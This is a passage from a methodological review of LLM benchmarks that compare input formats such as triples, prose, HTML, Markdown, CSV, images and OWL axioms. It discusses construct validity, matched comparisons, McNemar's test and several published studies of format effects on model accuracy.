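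The correlations also do not match the scores in the appendix:

| Sources | Correlation in the paper | Recomputed from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Text and graphs | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Text and code | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Text and logic | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| Graphs and logic | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Graphs and code | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Code and logic | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The three pairs that include text differ most. Chen and colleagues may have used another version of the text scores, which would also explain their average of 53%. In the published scores, text rather than logic stands out from the other sources.

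A likely reason is that the text datasets do not all measure the same thing. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and one way to check this is to see whether tests of the same skill agree with each other. Across the ten pairs of OneEval's five text datasets, the average correlation is about zero. BioTextQA and KCQAD have a correlation of −0.60, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. BioTextQA's odd scores and KCQAD's falsified documents probably both contribute. The four graph datasets agree much better, with an average correlation of about 0.58, and even PeopleRelQA's tiny scores rank the models in a similar order to the rest. This is a point in favour of Chen and colleagues, since it suggests that the graph datasets have something in common.

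The correlation between graph and code scores may not come from skill with graphs. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers use statistical models to infer general abilities from many benchmark scores, the inferred abilities often reflect model size, because larger models do better on almost everything. His alternative model estimates the effect of size separately, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. In OneEval, the three smallest models are all among the bottom four on graphs, so size or general ability could account for much of the correlation. For the same reason, the correlation does not support the paper's suggestion that training on graphs or code would help with the other, which would take a training experiment to test.

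OneEval's problems are common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact match was used for at least part of the scoring in 81.3%. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

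Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing the other skills a task requires, such as following a strict output format. For OneEval, a designer could give the models a correct answer set in plain words and ask them only to write it in the required notation. A model that fails at this would also fail SymTex-ASC, however well it reasons. The same check on ReportFixer would show whether Hunyuan-turbo's 2.2% reflects poor reading or formatting errors such as misplaced commas.

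## Comparing formats while holding the facts constant

Unlike OneEval, a matched comparison keeps the facts and questions the same and changes only the format. Researchers have run several, mostly on tables, and measured effects from less than one point to 56 points.

### Steps in a matched comparison

1. Write down the facts once, for example as triples, and settle the answer to every question from them.
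2. Convert the facts into each format, always starting from that one list.
3. Check that no version has lost or gained a fact.
4. Use the same instructions, answer format, length limit and scorer for every version.
5. Run every item in every format, more than once.
6. Compare the results item by item as well as on average.

The conversion is easy to get wrong. For instance, the prose version of the facts about *The Brindle Atlas* describes Quillmere Press as "a firm", but none of the triples contain that information. Only the prose would contain the answer to a question about what kind of organisation Quillmere Press is.

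A program that fills in templates, such as "The publisher of ___ is ___", keeps the facts intact but writes stilted prose. A language model writes more naturally but may change the facts. In *OMNIA* (2026), a model turned 500 triples, some possibly false, into sentences. It altered the meaning of 38 when given a one-line instruction, and of none when told to keep each triple as it stood, even if false, and to avoid negative wording. Preserving the meaning matters most in tests with altered facts, where a model given the triple `(Pride and Prejudice, author, Charlotte Brontë)` might write that Charlotte Brontë was not the author.

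A designer can check a conversion by reversing it. Someone who has not seen the triples lists every fact in the prose, and the designer compares that list with the triples. The names should also match across versions, which they did not in Canedo's comparison of graph formats.

### Equal scores that hide disagreements

Suppose that a model answers 200 questions twice, once from triples and once from prose:

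| | Right with prose | Wrong with prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with triples** | 110 | 30 |
| **Wrong with triples** | 30 | 30 |

The model scored 70% with both formats, but on 60 of the 200 items it was right with one and wrong with the other. Comparing only the averages would hide these differences.

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare paired results like these. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

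χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of items that the model got right only with triples, and c is the number it got right only with prose. Items with the same result in both formats drop out, because they carry no information about which format is better. If the formats were equally good, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. These are the results for the example above and two others:

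| Both right | Only triples right | Only prose right | Both wrong | Accuracy, triples | Accuracy, prose | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 70% | 0.02 |
| 107 | 37 | 23 | 33 | 72% | 65% | 2.8 |
| 126 | 18 | 4 | 52 | 72% | 65% | 7.7 |

The last two rows have the same accuracies, but only the last is good evidence that triples work better. In that row, the two formats gave different results on only 22 items, and triples did better on 18 of them. The row above has a split of 37 to 23, which could easily be chance. An analysis that ignored the pairing would treat the two rows alike and find neither gap significant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the extra precision from pairing "free", since it requires no more questions.

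When there are few disagreements, an exact version of the test treats each one as the toss of a fair coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this version. Five disagreements are never enough for significance at the 5% level, because five tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time.

McNemar's test can show whether one format is better overall, but not whether the format caused the 60 disagreements in the first example, because models can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this variation between runs is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. If two runs with the same triples disagreed on 55 items, the format would explain few of the 60 disagreements.

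Averaging several runs per item reduces this noise. Each item then has a score such as 2/3 instead of right or wrong, so the designer should replace McNemar's test with a paired t-test or a confidence interval for the average difference.

### Choosing between conflicting claims

*Format as a Prior* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when sources in two formats contradict each other. The team, which is not the one behind SKA-Bench, took 4,000 entries from ConflictBank, a public collection of contradictory claims with a passage of evidence for each. Pairing each entry's factual claim with its three counterclaims gives 12,000 pairs. In one example, one passage describes a politician as a provincial deputy in Barcelona, and another describes her as a member of the European Parliament.

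GPT-4o-mini converted some of the passages into tables, triples or infoboxes (boxes of labelled facts, like those beside Wikipedia articles), and the rest stayed as text. Liu and colleagues checked 600 of the conversions (5%) by hand and found that 592 (98.7%) preserved the facts.

In one test with conflicting sources, researchers first asked each of ten models every question 16 times without evidence. To exclude remembered facts, they kept an item only if the model never gave the factual claim. They then put the two sources in random order. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), another test of this kind, is stricter and runs every possible order, because many models strongly favour the source in a particular position.

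When the two sources had different formats, the models acknowledged both claims in 3% to 24% of their answers, depending on the model. When both sources were text passages, the range was 11% to 44%. Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing formats makes models more likely to overlook a source.

The evidence for this is less clear than it seems. The prompt asked for a concise answer, which discouraged models from giving both claims in any format. The rate also depended on which formats Liu and colleagues combined. Averaged over the ten models, it was 24% for a table with an infobox, not far below the 30% for two text passages, but 8% for an infobox with text. Tables and infoboxes are both brief, so a difference in length or detail may matter more than a difference in format.

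When models gave only one claim, they tended to favour text and graphs over tables and infoboxes. But GPT-4o-mini, which did the conversions, decided how much of each passage to keep. In one printed example, it reduced a story of about 300 words to a table with one row of four cells. In another, it turned a news report into ten triples. Both conversions preserve the main claim and so could pass the manual check, but the table has much less supporting detail.

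Liu and colleagues also ran a version in which the text and the structured source contained the same facts. These are the shares of one-sided answers that favoured the structured source over text, averaged over the ten models:

| Structured source | GPT-4o-mini chose how much to keep (%) | Same facts on both sides (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 51 | 34 |
| Table | 27 | 40 |
| Infobox | 29 | 24 |

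With the facts held constant, tables did better than graphs, so the apparent preference for graphs probably came from their extra detail. Another test supports this, as graphs with four triples won 33% of the one-sided answers against text, while graphs with twelve won 47%. Text still beat all three structured formats with the same facts, so some preference for text remains.

These results measure a model's preference between formats, which is different from its ability to read them. Suppose a table gives Quillmere Press as the publisher of *The Brindle Atlas*, and a passage gives Ostrel House. A model that answers "Ostrel House" may have misread the table, or it may have read both sources correctly and given the passage more weight. A designer could check by asking the same question with the table alone. If the model then answers "Quillmere Press", it can read the table. A model that reads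 both formats badly may also show no preference between them.

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues adjusted three models' attention so that both sources received the same total. Attention weights determine how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. After the adjustment, the models acknowledged both claims more often, but their preferences between formats barely changed. This suggests that overlooking a source is partly separate from preferring one format over another.

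### The same tables in several text formats and as images

Tests with one table at a time measure reading more directly. Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, wrote 629 tables in three formats: HTML, the language of web pages; Markdown, which puts vertical bars between cells; and LaTeX, a typesetting language. A program did the conversion and kept the rows and columns in the same order. They also made an image from each version. They then asked 700 questions from existing datasets and scored the answers by exact match. These are the results for some of the models:

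| Model | HTML (%) | Markdown (%) | LaTeX (%) | Image made from HTML (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.7 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.4 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.3 | 48.6 | 49.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 45.3 | 39.7 | 43.6 | 41.1 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 40.0 | 36.6 | 35.4 | 44.4 |

For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, scores on the three text formats differ by less than a point, which could easily be chance. The other models in the table show gaps of about two to six points, and HTML usually scores highest. Some of this difference may reflect how the models word their answers, since Qwen3-VL 30B scored much better when the scorer accepted a correct answer with other words around it.

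Replacing text with images had no consistent effect. Gemma 3 12B scored 11 points higher with HTML text than with an image, while Ministral scored four points lower. GPT-5.2 did slightly better with text, but this may be due to how the questions were chosen. Ahsan and colleagues decided which questions were hard by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash answer them from images, then made half of the final set hard questions. As with OneEval's hard subset, this may have lowered the two models' scores, and here it would affect their image scores most.

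Formats that work equally well for answering questions can still differ on other tasks. When GPT-5.2 had to give the size of a table from an image, it was right 32.9% of the time with images made from HTML and 80.3% with images made from Markdown. Instructions can matter even more than the format. When a task asks for the first cell, the answer depends on whether the header counts as a row, and telling GPT-5.2 whether to count it raised accuracy by 84 percentage points.

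When a table was too long for a model in one format, Ahsan and colleagues left out that item and averaged the rest. The scores of a few older models may therefore cover different questions in different formats. A matched comparison should drop any such item from every format.

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared Markdown with HTML on 2,000 items, using five open models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. In nine of the ten comparisons, scores for the two formats were within about two points of each other. The models' internal representations of the two formats also became increasingly similar in the later stages of computation, which may explain the small gaps.

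The exception was Llama 3.1 8B with step-by-step reasoning, which scored 62.4% with Markdown and 58.4% with HTML. The 95% intervals (±2.1 points each) just overlap, but the difference could still be real. If the formats were equally good, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time, even in an analysis that ignored the pairing. However, one such gap in ten comparisons is only modest evidence that the formats differ.

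Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score by 5.4 points with Markdown but by only 0.4 with HTML. If this gap is real, two researchers who each tested a different format could reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning helps this model read tables.

### The same document uploaded as different files

In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects when they uploaded the same content as different file types. They tested four commercial services, running on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen-Long. The 1,000 items were medical exam questions, patient records, decisions about people, and credit card accounts. They saved each item as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV (a spreadsheet format with commas between values), and every service processed every file three times.

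The largest drop was on the patient records, where Alibaba's service scored 56 points lower with CSV than with plain text. (The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 53.63%.) Exactly 56% of its decisions changed, so every change was from right to wrong. This suggests that the service systematically mishandled these CSV files. On the medical exam questions, the same service scored 1.6 points higher with CSV, although 20% of its answers changed.

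Two formats can produce similar scores but different answers. On the medical questions, Anthropic's service scored 57.2% with JSON and 55.4% with Markdown, but its answers differed between the two formats on 16% of the items.

Across all services and datasets, 41% of items received different decisions in at least two of the four formats. This figure overstates the effect of changing from one format to another, because a difference in any of the six pairs of formats counts. It also includes changes that would have happened between two runs with the same file.

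The format can also affect how much the decisions vary between runs. With plain text, JSON or Markdown, OpenAI's service made the same decision in all three runs for more than 95% of the patient records, but with CSV it did so for only 14%.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the services to list up to ten pieces of evidence for each decision. They sorted the evidence into categories, such as age or symptom, and compared the lists:

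similarity = categories in both lists / categories in either list

Suppose a service cites a symptom and a test result when it reads a text file, but age, job and a symptom when it reads a CSV file. The lists share one category out of four, so their similarity is 0.25. Zhang and colleagues counted any similarity below 0.3 as a change of evidence, and found such a change for 25% of items. In 36% of those cases, the decision stayed the same, so a test that scored only the decision would have missed them.

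In one published example, OpenAI's service had to decide which of two patients should receive care first. Given the text file, it mentioned a leg fracture and correctly gave them equal priority. Given the CSV file, it cited their jobs and put one of them first. A change like this is a good reason to check the evidence a model cites as well as its final decision, even though that evidence may not be what determined the answer.

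To check the conversions, two experts examined only 20 sets of files and found no differences in content. The true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, but errors in a few conversions could not explain a 56-point drop.

### Why the results differ

The main difference is probably what happens before the model receives the text. Ahsan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues put the written tables directly into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues uploaded files to services that process them first. OpenAI's service can run code to extract the contents, and others may split a file into pieces. The 56-point drop that Zhang and colleagues found therefore reflects how a whole service performed, including any processing before the model read the CSV.

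Pasting the contents of the CSV files into the prompt would show whether the drop comes from the file processing or from the model being bad at reading CSV. The difference doesn't matter much to someone who has to upload a file, but it does to anyone using the result to predict how a model will read a supplied source.

Some formats are also more alike than others. HTML and Markdown tables both have rows with headings at the top, and they contain the same readable words. The graph formats discussed earlier sometimes differed in whether they used names or codes, and the gaps between those formats were much larger for some models.

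The studies' results also can't be compared directly because they measure different things: a gap of two points in accuracy, a changed decision on 41% of items, and a preference for text over tables. Markdown and HTML could lead to different answers on many items despite the small gaps between their average scores, since the scores of Anthropic's service were also close despite many disagreements. Wang and colleagues' averages don't show whether this happened, but a count of the items on which the two formats disagreed would.

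The studies also tested different models. Those tested by Liu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues were mostly small. In TABVERSE, the text format hardly affected the strongest models, which fits the earlier finding that strong models are less sensitive to how a graph is written.

### Sources without an equally short prose version

Simple conversions change the length of the prompt. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test on telecommunications tables, Markdown used 42% fewer tokens than HTML, with competitive accuracy. Formats can also differ in what they make explicit. *Questionnaire meets LLM* (2025) compares six formats for survey data and notes that each keeps a different amount of structural information.

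The problem is more serious for ontologies. Take the earlier axiom about publishers:

```
SubClassOf(Book ObjectSomeValuesFrom(publisher Firm))
```

A short translation of the axiom is "Every book has a publisher that is a firm." Many readers would take this to mean that each book has exactly one publisher. A more careful translation is "Every book has at least one publisher that is a firm. It may also have other publishers, which need not be firms, and the source may not name any of them." This is much longer and spells out conventions that a reader of the axiom must already know. If a model did better with the careful translation than with the axiom, the reason could be the ordinary language or the added explanation.

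A designer can partly separate these by testing four versions:

| | Conventions left unstated | Conventions explained |
|---|---|---|
| **OWL** | The axiom alone | The axiom with a note on what it leaves open |
| **Prose** | The short translation | The careful translation |

Comparing the two rows shows the effect of the notation, and comparing the two columns shows the effect of the explanation. The versions will still differ in length, so the designer should report the number of tokens in each.

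Programs raise a similar difficulty. This one is very short:

```python
def f(n):
    return n if n < 2 else f(n - 1) + f(n - 2)
```

A literal description would be "If the number is below 2, the result is the number itself. Otherwise, find the results for the numbers one and two below it, and add them." This keeps the reasoning the same, but it is longer than the program, and a reader has to notice that the rule applies again to each smaller number. "The function gives the Fibonacci numbers" is shorter, but it names a famous sequence. A model could then recall that f(7) is 13 without working through any rule, so the question would test memory instead of reading.
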